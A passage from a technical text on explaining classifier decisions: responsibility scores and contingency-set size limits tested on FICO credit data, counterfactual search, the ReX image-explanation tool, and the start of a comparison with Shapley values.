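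Hardness results describe the worst case, and a trained classifier may be much easier to analyze than those in the proofs. Huang and colleagues test relevancy for monotonic classifiers with a method that needs only black-box access. A satisfiability solver picks a set of features that includes the one in question. The method keeps these at their actual values and sets all the others first to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the two labels differ, the set doesn't guarantee the label, and the solver must add a feature. If they agree, the method repeats the test with the feature in question varied as well. If the labels now differ, the feature is relevant. Otherwise, the solver rules out the set and tries another.

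Their example is a classifier that returns 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and ignores a fourth feature. For an entity whose four features are all 1, the method can establish on its second proposal, {1, 2}, that the first feature is relevant. The number of proposals grows exponentially in the worst case, but in their experiments the solver took far less time than running the classifier.

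For an open model, a solver can also search for minimal change sets one at a time. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that finding one takes fewer calls to a decision procedure than finding one abductive explanation. Each feature in a minimal change set of size m has an x-Resp of at least 1/m, so the analyst has a lower bound even if the search stops before finding the smallest set.

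## Decisions left unexplained by a size limit

A size limit on contingency sets keeps the number of classifier runs manageable, but it leaves some entities without an explanation. In a 2020 experiment on the FICO credit data, Bertossi and colleagues allowed contingency sets of at most one feature, and RESP gave no explanation for 101 (9.9%) of the 1,020 customers whom their classifier rated as high risk.

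### The FICO experiment

The FICO data show whether each customer was ever more than 90 days late with a payment. Bertossi and colleagues removed 588 of the 10,459 records because all their values were missing, and randomly set aside 1,975 records for testing. They then sorted the values of the 23 features into 165 buckets. Some buckets hold codes instead of measurements. For example, "external risk estimate" has three buckets for records that are missing, outdated or inapplicable.

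The classifier is a small neural network with two layers of logistic regression. It divides the features into ten groups, such as credit inquiries or late payments. For each group, the first layer adds up the weights of the customer's buckets and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1. The second layer combines the ten risks into one, and a customer whose combined risk is above 0.5 gets label 1. The model has an AUC of 0.812, so a randomly chosen late payer gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one about 81% of the time.

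One high-risk customer had an overall risk of 0.6146, and raising her external risk estimate from 61 to 81 was enough to give her label 0. No change to one or two features gave any of the 101 unexplained customers that label.

### Which customers get no explanation

With a size limit of c, an entity gets no explanation exactly when its distance to reversal, d, is greater than c + 1. The highest x-Resp is 1/d, as shown earlier, so the smallest contingency set that gives any feature a score has d − 1 features. For RESP, redrawing a feature must also be able to produce the value that reverses the label. The product distribution, which Bertossi and colleagues used for the FICO data, guarantees this for every value in the data, but the empirical distribution does not.

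Each of the 101 customers therefore needed at least three changes, and the other 919 needed one or two. The unexplained customers are the furthest from the decision boundary only if we measure distance by the number of features that must change. A customer can be close to the threshold and still need many changes. The earlier bank, for example, refuses anyone with 12 or more penalty points. One applicant has 20 points, but 9 of them come from a single mark, so removing it gets him the loan. Another has 14 points from 14 minor marks and must remove three. With a limit of one change, only the second applicant gets no explanation, although he is much closer to the threshold.

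Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) point out in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that United States law requires lenders to give "principal reasons" to consumers whom they refuse credit. A lender that relied on RESP with a limit of one could not have given a reason to one in ten of the high-risk customers in this experiment.

### Five marks in a ring

A size limit can hide every cause of a decision. Suppose a bank arranges five warning marks in a ring, so that mark 1 is next to marks 2 and 5, and refuses any applicant who has two neighbouring marks. One applicant has all five.

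| Marks removed | Possible choices | Choices that get her the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If she removes two marks, three remain, and any three marks in a ring of five include a pair of neighbours, so her distance to reversal is 3. Every mark has an x-Resp of 1/3. For mark 1, {2, 4} is a contingency set. Removing those two leaves marks 1, 3 and 5, and the bank still refuses her because 1 and 5 are neighbours. Removing mark 1 as well gets her the loan. The same argument applies to the other marks because the ring is symmetric.

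An analyst with a limit of one tries all 15 changes of one or two marks, and the bank refuses every time. She would get the same result from a bank that refuses everybody. Raising the limit to two solves the problem here, but larger rings need higher limits. In a ring of 23 marks, at most 11 can remain without two being neighbours, so approval requires removing 12, and the analyst would find no explanation with any limit below 11.

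### Results on other data

Nobody appears to have repeated the FICO experiment. The closest extension is Lackner's 2023 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, *Score-based Explanations of Classification Outcomes and Answers to Database Queries*, which applies the same scores to other datasets.

One dataset describes blood donors by four features: the months since their first and latest donations, the number of donations and the total volume. The classifier predicts whether they will donate again. After bucketing, there are 400 possible combinations of values, and the classifier gives 393 of them the unwanted label. Lackner scored all 393 and found that COUNTER was almost always 0. Only seven combinations have the wanted label, and each is one change away from 14 others, so at most 98 of the 393 can have a counterfactual cause. The median x-Resp was about 1/3 for both the number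 of donations and the volume, so with a limit of one, each of these features would have scored 0 in at least half the cases.

However, these cases are not a sample of real people. They include combinations such as fewer than three donations totalling more than 1,750 cubic centimetres of blood. Lackner also scored 66 people from a German credit dataset whom the classifier had rated as bad risks. In a version with nine features, the savings account, the checking account and the length of the loan were each counterfactual causes for almost everyone, so the analyst could have explained nearly all of these decisions without contingency sets. The 9.9% in the FICO experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold for other classifiers.

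### Missing causes in explained decisions

Even when an entity gets an explanation, some of its features may score 0 only because their contingency sets are larger than the limit. In the earlier example with six marks in the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and 5–6, an analyst with a limit of one finds the three marks that score 1/2. The other three have an x-Resp of 1/4, but their contingency sets need three features, so the analyst gives them 0, the same score that a postcode ignored by the bank would get. This could have happened to any of the 919 explained customers in the FICO experiment, and the count of 101 doesn't include such cases.

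With x-Resp, the scores missed because of the size limit are always lower than the ones the analyst finds. With RESP, they can be higher, so the limit can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a bank lends to everyone from Luxembourg and refuses anyone else who has at least one of three marks. One customer in 1,000 comes from Luxembourg, and each mark is absent in 90% of customers. An applicant from another country has all three marks. Her place of origin scores 0.001 with an empty contingency set. Removing a mark changes the decision only once the other two are removed, so each mark scores 0.9/3 = 0.3. If contingency sets are limited to one feature, all three marks score 0, and the bank can explain the refusal only by her not coming from Luxembourg.

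The analyst can use the best score found to tell whether the size limit might have hidden a higher-scoring feature. A feature that needs more than c contingent changes can't score above 1/(c + 2), which is 1/3 for a limit of one. If the best score is higher than that, no missing feature could overtake it. If the best score is only 0.001, a missing feature might still score higher.

### What an empty result proves

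If the analyst has tried every change that the limit allows and found nothing, d is at least c + 2, so no x-Resp or RESP score can exceed 1/(c + 2). Every score for each of the 101 FICO customers is therefore at most 1/3. The bound also applies to a feature that scores 0 when other features don't, so "at most 1/3" would be a more accurate entry than 0.

An empty result doesn't show that some change would work. Cheon and colleagues discuss this problem for their own score, which is the share of permitted changes to one feature that would reverse a refusal. If every feature scores 0, the customer may need to change several features together, or there may be nothing she can do. In their example of the second case, a model predicts that everyone aged 60 or over will fail to repay, whatever their savings. Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender withhold the explanation in such cases and notify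 the developers or a regulator. For a customer who needs several changes, they suggest a warning not to treat the features as independent.

If every feature may change, each unexplained FICO customer's label can be reversed. The classifier gave label 0 to the other 955 people in the test set, and copying all 23 feature values from any one of them would reverse the customer's label. Her distance to reversal is therefore between 3 and 23. The analyst can lower the upper bound without running the classifier again by finding which of the 955 differs from her in the fewest features.

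### The price of a higher limit

The FICO features have about seven buckets each, so each of a customer's values has about six alternatives. The table shows how many altered inputs the analyst must test for one customer, and how long this takes at a thousand runs per second. Each row counts only changes of exactly that row's size.

| Features changed | Size limit | Altered inputs | Time for one customer | Time for 101 customers |
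|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 138 | 0.1 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 9,108 | 9 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 382,536 | 6 minutes | 11 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 11,476,080 | 3 hours | 13 days |

Finer buckets make the search slower still. Bertossi and colleagues timed RESP on the card-fraud data, again with contingency sets of at most one feature. The data had 30 features, and a logistic regression classifier had labelled 846 transactions as fraudulent. Scoring all 846 took less than 4 minutes with 10 buckets per feature. It took about 11 hours with 500 buckets, mostly because of the contingency sets of size one.

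Raising the limit to two would multiply the number of inputs by about 84 with 10 buckets and by more than 4,600 with 500. If the running times grew in proportion, they would be between five and six hours with 10 buckets and almost six years with 500.

This suggests using coarse buckets and spending the time on larger contingency sets, especially as the top features were much the same with 10 buckets as with 500. But coarse buckets can leave more decisions unexplained. Bertossi and colleagues represented each bucket by the mean of its values, so with 10 buckets of equal size, the most extreme value the analyst can try is the average of a tenth of the data. The analyst can't try a more extreme value that might have reversed the label.

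### Searching further for the unexplained

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit only for entities that have no explanation. Testing every three-feature change would take about 11 hours for the 101 customers without one, compared with four and a half days for all 1,020. The search remains exhaustive, so it gives either an explanation or a tighter bound. The bank should report the limit with each score, because a feature that needs two contingent changes would get 1/3 for a customer tested at the higher limit and 0 for one tested at the lower limit.

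Knowledge of the classifier can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Several FICO features are monotonic, so the risk can only move one way as the value rises, and Bertossi and colleagues trained their model to respect this. The analyst then only has to test the most favourable bucket for each of these features. If all 23 features were monotonic, testing three-feature changes would take 1,771 runs per customer instead of 382,536.

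An analyst with access to the weights could have found each customer's distance to reversal without a size limit. Within each of the ten groups, the best m changes are the m that lower the group's total most. The analyst could therefore work out the lowest possible risk for each group and each number of changes, then compare all 76,800 ways to combine the groups. For scorecards, which add up points for each bucket and are common in banking, Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, sets up an exact search for the closest successful change, with an optional cap on the number of features. He adds that, for studies of fairness, a certificate that no change would work can be as relevant as a successful change. Neither search is possible if the bank reveals only its labels.

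A heuristic search is faster and works on a black box, but it can't prove that a smaller change doesn't exist. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, describe a program that they wrote with Suciu and another colleague. It uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Change one feature of the original entity, trying up to 20 new values for each feature and choosing common values more often.
2. Keep the 100 best versions. Those with a reversed label come first, in order of their closeness to the original.
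3. Change another feature in each of these versions, combine pairs of them, and select the best 100 again.
4. Stop when the five best versions all have the reversed label and stay the same from one round to the next.

The program ranks versions that still have the old label by how close the classifier's numerical output is to the desired result, so it has less information for ranking them if it receives only labels.

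Schleich and Zhang tested their program on Taiwanese credit-card data, with a decision tree as the classifier. It found a successful change for every customer they tested, in less than 300 milliseconds on average. It changed an average of 1.27 of the 14 features, so at most 13.5% of the customers can have needed three or more changes. The program also succeeded every time on artificial classifiers that required up to 12 changes, and its running time grew only in proportion to the number of changes. Schleich and Zhang didn't test it on the FICO data, so we don't know how many of the 101 customers it would help.

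The two kinds of search work well together because an exhaustive search with a limit of one has already ruled out changes of one or two features for these customers. If the program finds three changes that reverse a customer's label, her distance to reversal is exactly 3 and her highest x-Resp is exactly 1/3. If the smallest set it finds has four changes, her highest x-Resp is either 1/4 or 1/3.

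### Scoring sets of features

Another possible remedy is to score several features together. Lackner's COUNTER+ is the expected drop in the label when the analyst redraws a set of features at once. In the ring of five marks, if applicants have each mark independently with probability one half, redrawing marks 1, 2 and 4 gets the applicant her loan one time in eight, so the set scores 0.125.

Every pair of marks still scores 0. Under the product distribution, a set scores above zero exactly when it contains a change set, so scoring sets of up to c + 1 features leaves the same entities unexplained as RESP with a limit of c. Scoring sets of every size is rarely practical, since 23 features form more than eight million sets. Lackner managed to score every set for nine features but not for 20. Larger sets also tend to score higher. For example, redrawing all five marks in the ring gives 0.34,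 although the applicant has to change only three.

It may be better to choose the sets by subject. The ten groups in the FICO classifier contain between one and four features each. With six alternatives per feature, testing every change within a single group takes 5,898 runs per customer, fewer than the 9,246 required for a limit of one, and includes some changes to three or four features. A group is also easy to describe to a customer, who might be told that the reason was her history of late payments as a whole. This method would miss any change that requires features from different groups, so it can supplement the ordinary search but not replace it.

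### How much do large contingency sets explain?

A size limit would do little harm if the explanations it excludes were worthless. Bertossi and colleagues, arguing against the empirical distribution, call explanations with contingency sets of eight or more features meaningless. Schleich and Zhang say counterfactuals with too many changes are "of little interest" to a customer. Lackner similarly argues for stopping the search early, on the grounds that larger contingency sets are less informative about a feature.

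The argument for a size limit is convincing for very large contingency sets. A feature that matters only after eight other features change scores at most 1/9, and those changes would describe almost a different applicant. RESP also lets the analyst pick the most helpful values for the contingency set, so a larger set makes it easier to find an unusual combination that happens to work.

But the argument doesn't support a limit as low as one. A customer might reasonably lower her card balance, pay her bills on time and make no new credit applications for six months. Those are three changes, so with a limit of one the bank would tell her nothing. The set of changes would help her, but the scores alone wouldn't help much, because in cases like the ring every feature gets 1/3.

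Even if the bank doesn't search any further, it can report the bound, because the analyst has already run the necessary tests. It could tell each of the 101 customers that no change to one or two entries in her file would have given her a better rating. She would then have reason not to expect much from a single improvement, but she would still need a successful set of changes to know where to start.

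## Approximate responsibility for image classifiers

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so an analyst can't try out contingency sets pixel by pixel. Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, masks large blocks of pixels and then examines more closely the blocks that affect the label. It approximates sufficient responsibility, which measures what is enough to keep a label, whereas x-Resp measures what would reverse it.

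### Keeping a label and reversing it

An explanation is a minimal set of features that keeps the label while the rest are masked. A feature's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. The table compares this score with x-Resp for four banks. The customer always has all three marks, and masking a feature sets it to 0.

| The bank refuses if | Explanations | Sufficient responsibility of a, b, c | Minimal change sets | x-Resp of a, b, c |
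|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND (b OR c) | {a, b}, {a, c} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | {a}, {b, c} | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| a OR (b AND c) | {a}, {b, c} | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | {a, b}, {a, c} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| b OR c | {b}, {c} | 0, 1, 1 | {b, c} | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| a AND b AND c | {a, b, c} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | {a}, {b}, {c} | 1, 1, 1 |

At the first bank, debt has an x-Resp of 1 but a sufficient responsibility of only 1/2, because high debt leads to a refusal only if the customer also has one of the other marks. The last two rows show that alternatives have opposite effects on the two scores. When either of two marks is enough for a refusal, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1 but an x-Resp of only 1/2.

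This makes sufficient responsibility convenient for photographs, which often contain more evidence than the classifier needs. If a picture shows two dogs and either would be enough for the label "dog", both can score highly, even though masking one would not change the label. x-Resp is more useful to a customer who wants a loan, but an engineer may want to know what the classifier recognised. Chockler and colleagues note that a nonsensical explanation may be a sign of a faulty classifier.

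Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, describe a complete explanation as a minimal set of pixels for which the classifier keeps its label when everything else is masked and changes it when only that set is masked. At the third bank, {b} is a sufficient explanation but not a complete one, because even without b the bank would still refuse the customer for mark c. The complete explanation is {b, c}.

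### How ReX works

ReX ranks the pixels and then uses the ranking to build an explanation:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangular regions.
2. Run the classifier on each combination of visible regions, with the rest masked. There are 15 combinations, but one is the whole image, so this takes 14 new runs.
3. Score each region by the smallest successful combination that needs it. A region that is enough alone gets 1, and two regions that work only as a pair get 1/2 each.
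4. Split the regions of a successful combination into four parts each and repeat the test. If two regions work only as a pair, keep one fully visible while splitting the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when the parts have fewer than ten pixels or all four get the same score. Divide each part's score evenly among its pixels.
6. Start again with a new random split, 20 times in all, and average the pixel scores.
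7. Reveal the pixels on a masked image, from the highest score to the lowest, until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

The repeated starts are necessary because a bad split can fail to locate the important object. If the object is in the middle of the picture, for example, all four quadrants may get the same score. Dividing each region's score by its area reduces the effect of such splits. A quadrant of 12,544 pixels with a score of 1/4 adds 0.00002 to each pixel's total, while a region of eight pixels with a score of 1/2 adds 0.0625.

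Chockler and colleagues illustrate the effect of adding starts with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. After one start, the map of scores is crude. After ten, it has two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100, the highest peak is around the rear tyre, which is enough by itself for the classifier to assign the label "bus".

The number of classifier runs is at most of the order of

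2^s × n × N

where s is the number of regions per split, n the number of pixels and N the number of starts. With s = 4, n = 50,176 and N = 20, this is about 16 million. That is a worst case in which ReX refines the whole image down to single pixels. By default it follows only one successful combination at a time, the one with the smallest area. If one region is enough at every stage and the splits are even, seven rounds produce parts of fewer than ten pixels, and 20 starts take 1,960 runs. An exact search might have to try every subset of the 50,176 pixels.

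This saving depends on an assumption, stated by Chockler and colleagues, that the pixels with the highest responsibility are in the regions with the highest responsibility. The assumption can fail. Suppose two pixels, one in each top corner of a picture, are together enough for the label, and so is a patch of 100 pixels at the bottom left. Each corner pixel has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2, and each patch pixel has 1/100. But if ReX splits the picture into quadrants, the two top quadrants have a responsibility of 1/2 each and the bottom-left quadrant has 1. ReX may then refine only the bottom-left quadrant and return 100 pixels when two would have been enough.

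Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially with adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a classifier), but say they don't encounter it in practice. Objects in photographs occupy connected areas, so an important pixel usually has important neighbours.

Step 7 can also include unnecessary pixels. Suppose pixels p and q together are enough to produce the label, as are r and s, and all four have the same score. If ReX reveals them in the order p, r, q, the label returns once q is revealed, even though r is unnecessary. The explanation always keeps the label, because ReX has just checked it by running the classifier. But it may not be minimal, because ReX has no final step that tries to remove pixels.

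### Two formulas for a region's score

The algorithm that Chockler and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't match their definition of sufficient responsibility. It gives a region a score of

1/(k + 1)

where k is the size of the region's smallest contingency set, here a set of other regions to mask. This is the ordinary degree of responsibility, with the complete image as the starting point.

Suppose the classifier works like the first bank. It returns the label if region a and at least one of b and c are visible, and region d has no effect. Region a then scores 1 by the printed formula, but its sufficient responsibility is 1/2. Both measures give 1/2 for b and c and 0 for d.

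The printed algorithm also leaves out the condition that masking a contingency set together with the region in question must change the label. This condition appears only in the text beside the algorithm. Without it, all four regions would get the same score, including the irrelevant region d.

The paper's example matches the definition, not the formula. Two regions on the left of an image are both necessary for its label and together sufficient for it, and Chockler and colleagues give each a score of 0.5. The printed formula would give each a score of 1, because masking either one loses the label. *You Only Explain Once* (2023), which uses ReX, also describes the version based on sufficiency, in which, if the smallest set of parts that restores the label has five members, the pixels in each part score 1/5.

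The formula is probably left over from an earlier draft, in which Chockler and colleagues defined responsibility using contingency sets and gave the same algorithm. ReX's documentation doesn't show which rule the software applies, since its *resp_maps* page names the scoring function without giving the formula.

Either rule produces explanations that keep the label, because step 7 tests for this. The choice of rule affects the ranking, and therefore the size of the explanation and the look of the heat map. Under either rule, the pixel scores shouldn't be treated as estimates of exact responsibility. If the smallest explanation that contains a pixel has 1,000 pixels, that pixel's exact responsibility is 0.001, but ReX bases its score on numbers of regions and then divides by their area. According to its *Configuration* page, ReX can also multiply the maps from different starts instead of adding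 them, which changes the scores again.

### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer (ViT), using four sets of photographs. ImageNet-mini has only labels, while VOC2012 and ECSSD also have human-drawn outlines of the main objects. The researchers made the fourth set, "Photobombing", by placing black patches on ImageNet pictures without changing their labels.

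The rival tools rank pixels in different ways. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal layers, so it needs white-box access. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour when some segments are hidden. RISE averages the results of many random maskings, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The table gives the average explanation size on ImageNet-mini as a percentage of the image.

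| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX's explanations had the smallest average size in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Their size also varied less from one picture to the next. On ImageNet-mini with ResNet50, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points for ReX and 8.4 for Grad-CAM.

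This comparison favours ReX, which is designed to find small explanations. The other tools don't return a sufficient set of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied step 7 of their own method to each tool's ranking to extract one. They argue that size is a natural measure for explanations that are supposed to be minimal, since a larger set contains more irrelevant pixels. The comparison is a reasonable test of which ranking leads to a small sufficient set, but it doesn't show that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values badly. All the tools ran with default settings, so some might have done better with tuning.

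The results also do not show how close ReX gets to the smallest possible explanation. Chockler and colleagues call its explanations "very close to minimal" and say that they average 3% to 5% of the image, but an explanation that small could still be several times larger than necessary. The range also excludes the transformer, for which explanations averaged 14% to 22% of the image.

Approximate values can be checked directly only on classifiers simple enough for exact computation. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) does this for Boolean formulae, using exact values as the ground truth, and adapts ReX to tabular data under the name B-ReX.

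ReX is faster than one might expect of a black-box method. On one Nvidia A40 graphics card, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a map, and RISE took about 10. Gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds, except Grad-CAM, which was almost instantaneous. With the time to extract an explanation included, ReX took about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM about 4. Extraction took longer for Grad-CAM because its pixel ranking was noisier, so more pixels had to be revealed.

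### Where ReX does not lead

Chockler and colleagues also used insertion and deletion curves, two common tests of a pixel ranking. For insertion, they revealed pixels from the highest-ranked down and measured how quickly the classifier became confident in the original label. For deletion, they masked pixels in the same order and measured how quickly it lost confidence. Researchers usually want a large area under the insertion curve and a small one under the deletion curve.

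ReX had the best insertion score in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. It scored highest on every dataset with ResNet50, but LIME scored higher than ReX on every dataset with the transformer. On ImageNet-mini, for example, LIME scored 0.73 and ReX 0.69. LIME and Grad-CAM also scored higher than ReX on the Photobombing pictures with ConvNeXt. The paper's general claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion is therefore too strong.

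ReX never had the best deletion score. With ResNet50 on ImageNet-mini it scored 0.34, worse than the 0.10 for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of KernelSHAP. Chockler and colleagues respond that deletion is a poor measure of quality when an image contains several explanations. They show a photograph of a starfish with four peaks of responsibility, each leading to a different sufficient set. Its insertion score is a high 0.97, but its deletion score is 0.32 because the label doesn't change until the masking has damaged all four areas. A photograph of a bison with a single peak has a deletion score of 0.1.

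The distinction between the two kinds of responsibility supports this argument. Insertion tests which pixels are enough to produce a label, which is what ReX is meant to find, while deletion tests which pixels would remove the label if they were taken away, which is closer to x-Resp. A ranking that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other, so the test should fit the purpose. A poor deletion score still matters to an analyst who wants to know which pixels are necessary for the label.

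The comparison with human outlines is mixed too. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, 64% of an average ReX explanation was inside the outlined object, about twice the share for any other tool. On ECSSD it came behind at least one rival with every classifier:

| Classifier | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| ViT | 53% | 55% | 25% |
| ConvNeXt | 57% | 58% | 68% |

For the transformer, the paper's text gives the shares as 0.73 for LIME and 0.72 for ReX, but these figures match the insertion scores in its table, not the overlap. The difference is small either way. Chockler and colleagues add that ReX still includes fewer stray pixels in total because its explanations are smaller. For ResNet50, multiplying the averages puts stray pixels at about 1.6% of the image for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM.

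Overlap with an outline is weak evidence because a classifier may be using the background. If it recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation will include water. The black patches are a better test because the classifier gave the same label without them. With ResNet50, about 97% of an average ReX explanation was outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

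### The choice of masking value

Every sufficient explanation depends on the values that replace the hidden pixels. If the first bank's example used a mask value of 1 instead of 0, the fully masked entity would match the customer's, and the bank would refuse it. The empty set would then be the only explanation, and every feature would score 0.

If the classifier gives a fully masked image the same label as the photograph, the explanation is empty. A pixel that already has the masking value can't be in any minimal explanation, because revealing it changes nothing. With a black mask, for example, ReX can't detect when a pixel matters because it is black.

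ReX's default masking value is 0, which isn't always black. Its *Command line usage* page says that 0 "could mean a number of things", most commonly a black square. ReX applies the mask after normalising the image, which for many classifiers includes subtracting an average colour. With the ImageNet averages in the documentation, 0 is a medium grey, with red, green and blue values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. Users can choose another number or use the minimum or mean of the data.

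A photograph with most of its area blanked out, in any colour, looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare how much of an image different classifiers need, acknowledges that virtually every masked image is out of distribution. The classifier's answer may therefore partly reflect how it treats large blank areas. The explanations in the paper almost always lie inside or overlap a human-drawn outline of the object, which is somewhat reassuring.

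More natural replacements for the hidden pixels might help. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to three-dimensional brain scans, cites earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi that tried blurring, noise and constant colours. It also reports that a value of 0 has worked well on slices of brain-tumour scans, and concludes that the best mask depends on the data, the task and the model. Another solution is to require that the label stay the same whatever the hidden pixels contain, as an abductive explanation does. Chockler and colleagues reject this for images because it gives much less intuitive results.

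According to the ReX documentation, explanations are often very small and the classifier often has very low confidence in them. Because of tiny rounding differences, a set of pixels can keep the label when the computer processes 64 images together but lose it when the computer processes them one at a time. To guard against this, users can set a minimum confidence, and ReX will keep adding pixels until the classifier reaches it. They could also repeat the analysis with two or three masks and trust the regions that appear each time.

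### Several explanations for one image

The starfish has four explanations, but step 7 returns only one. ReX looks for others using spotlights, which are circular windows placed on the map of scores. It searches each window for a sufficient set of pixels. If there is none, ReX enlarges or moves the window and tries again. By default it uses ten spotlights and keeps only explanations that don't overlap, although users can permit some overlap.

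Separate explanations show which parts of an image are enough to produce a label. In the bus photograph, both tyres have high scores, but the rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one. A viewer who saw two bright spots on a heat map could not tell whether the classifier needed both tyres or just one of them.

Having several explanations can also make the label harder to change. If revealing more pixels never loses the label, masking must damage all four of the starfish's separate explanations to change it. At least four pixels must therefore change, so no pixel can have an x-Resp above 1/4 under the same mask. Real image classifiers, however, sometimes lose the label when more pixels are revealed.

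Ten spotlights can miss an explanation, so the number found is only a minimum. An explanation made of distant parts may also be larger than any window the program tries. For example, one explanation for the bus image combines areas on both sides of the person.

### Medical images

Medical scans are a natural use for ReX, because proprietary classifiers are common in healthcare. *MRxaI*, a 2025 paper by Blake, Kelly and colleagues, compared several tools on brain scans. Chockler and colleagues report that LIME did badly because it relied on dividing the scan into segments with no medical meaning, while ReX did well because it makes its own random splits. Chockler and Kelly both co-wrote *MRxaI*, so the comparison isn't independent evidence. ReX's *Background information* page also lists an adaptation for Raman spectroscopy, which identifies substances from the light they scatter.

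The method suits positive diagnoses because, when a classifier detects a tumour, a doctor can check whether the sufficient pixels are where the tumour is. Negative diagnoses are harder to explain because there is no tumour to show. If the classifier labels a blank image "no tumour", the explanation of every healthy result is the empty set. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask what would have to change in a scan for the classifier to label it as diseased, which is the question behind x-Resp.

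Other researchers often answer it with a second neural network that draws a diseased version of the scan. Kelly and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another, so a doctor can't tell which network is responsible for a feature of the drawing. Their own method takes pixel values from the ReX explanations of real positive scans:

1. Find the positive scan that is closest to the negative one, and look up its explanation.
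2. List the pixel values in that explanation.
3. Mark out a small rectangle on the negative scan, at the same location as the explanation or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label stays negative, take larger steps, up to a limit on how different the scan may become. If that fails, try a larger rectangle.
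6. Once the label changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

They applied this to 560 brain images and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, some of them wrongly. They report that the method changed the classifiers' predictions and produced images closer to the originals than the generative methods did. The method needs no additional training and always gives the same result for the same inputs. The published algorithm doesn't rerun the classifier after smoothing, so users should check that the classifier still gives the finished image the new label.

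A successful change also gives a lower bound on the highest x-Resp, which is 1/400 if the altered rectangle measures 20 by 20 pixels.

Kelly and colleagues intend the altered scans for auditing classifiers, not for predicting how a disease would look. In one case, a classifier missed a tumour that an expert had marked, and the altered scan showed how much brighter or darker part of the image had to be before the classifier reported it. In other cases, a medically meaningless change might be enough to make the classifier diagnose disease. Such a scan would be useless as an illustration of a tumour, but it would give the hospital a good reason to distrust the classifier.

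## Responsibility and Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is probably the best-known attribution score, and Bertossi and colleagues chose it as the main score to compare with RESP. It treats feature values as players in a cooperative game and uses a 1953 formula to give each one its Shapley value, a share of the joint result. The analyst reveals the values one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected label, whereas for responsibility she would change the values themselves.

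### Revealing the features one by one

An entity's expected label starts at the average label in the population and changes as the analyst reveals the entity's feature values one at a time, until it equals the actual label. Each feature's contribution is the change in the expected label when she reveals its value. This change depends on which values she has already revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

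Let v(S) be the average label of the entities that agree with e\* on the features in S. For n features,

SHAP(e\*, F) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {F}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of features other than F. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before F.

In the loan example, L = a AND (b OR c) and the customer has all three marks. Suppose again that half of all applicants have each mark, independently of the others. The expected label is 3/8 before the analyst reveals any marks and 3/4 if she reveals only the debt. It is 1/2 if she reveals the missed payment, the inquiries or both, but not the debt. It is 1 if she reveals the debt and at least one other mark.

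| Order | High debt (a) | Missed payment (b) | Many inquiries (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| c, b, a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average (SHAP) | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

The three scores add up to 5/8, the difference between her label of 1 and the average label of 3/8.

RESP gives the same scores: 0.5 for the debt and 0.25 each for the missed payment and the inquiries. The debt scores twice as much as the missed payment under RESP, but five and a half times as much under SHAP, because the two methods treat the inquiries differently. For RESP, the analyst removes the inquiries, so the missed payment matters as much as the debt and its score is only halved. For SHAP, she reveals the inquiries instead of removing them. In half of the orders, she reveals them before the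 missed payment, which then adds nothing. In the other half, they are still unknown and the customer might have them anyway, so the missed payment adds only 1/4 or 1/8. The debt adds at least 3/8 in every order because nothing can replace it.

### The level that SHAP shares with COUNTER

SHAP can be split into n levels according to how many other features the analyst has revealed before F. In the loan example, the levels are:

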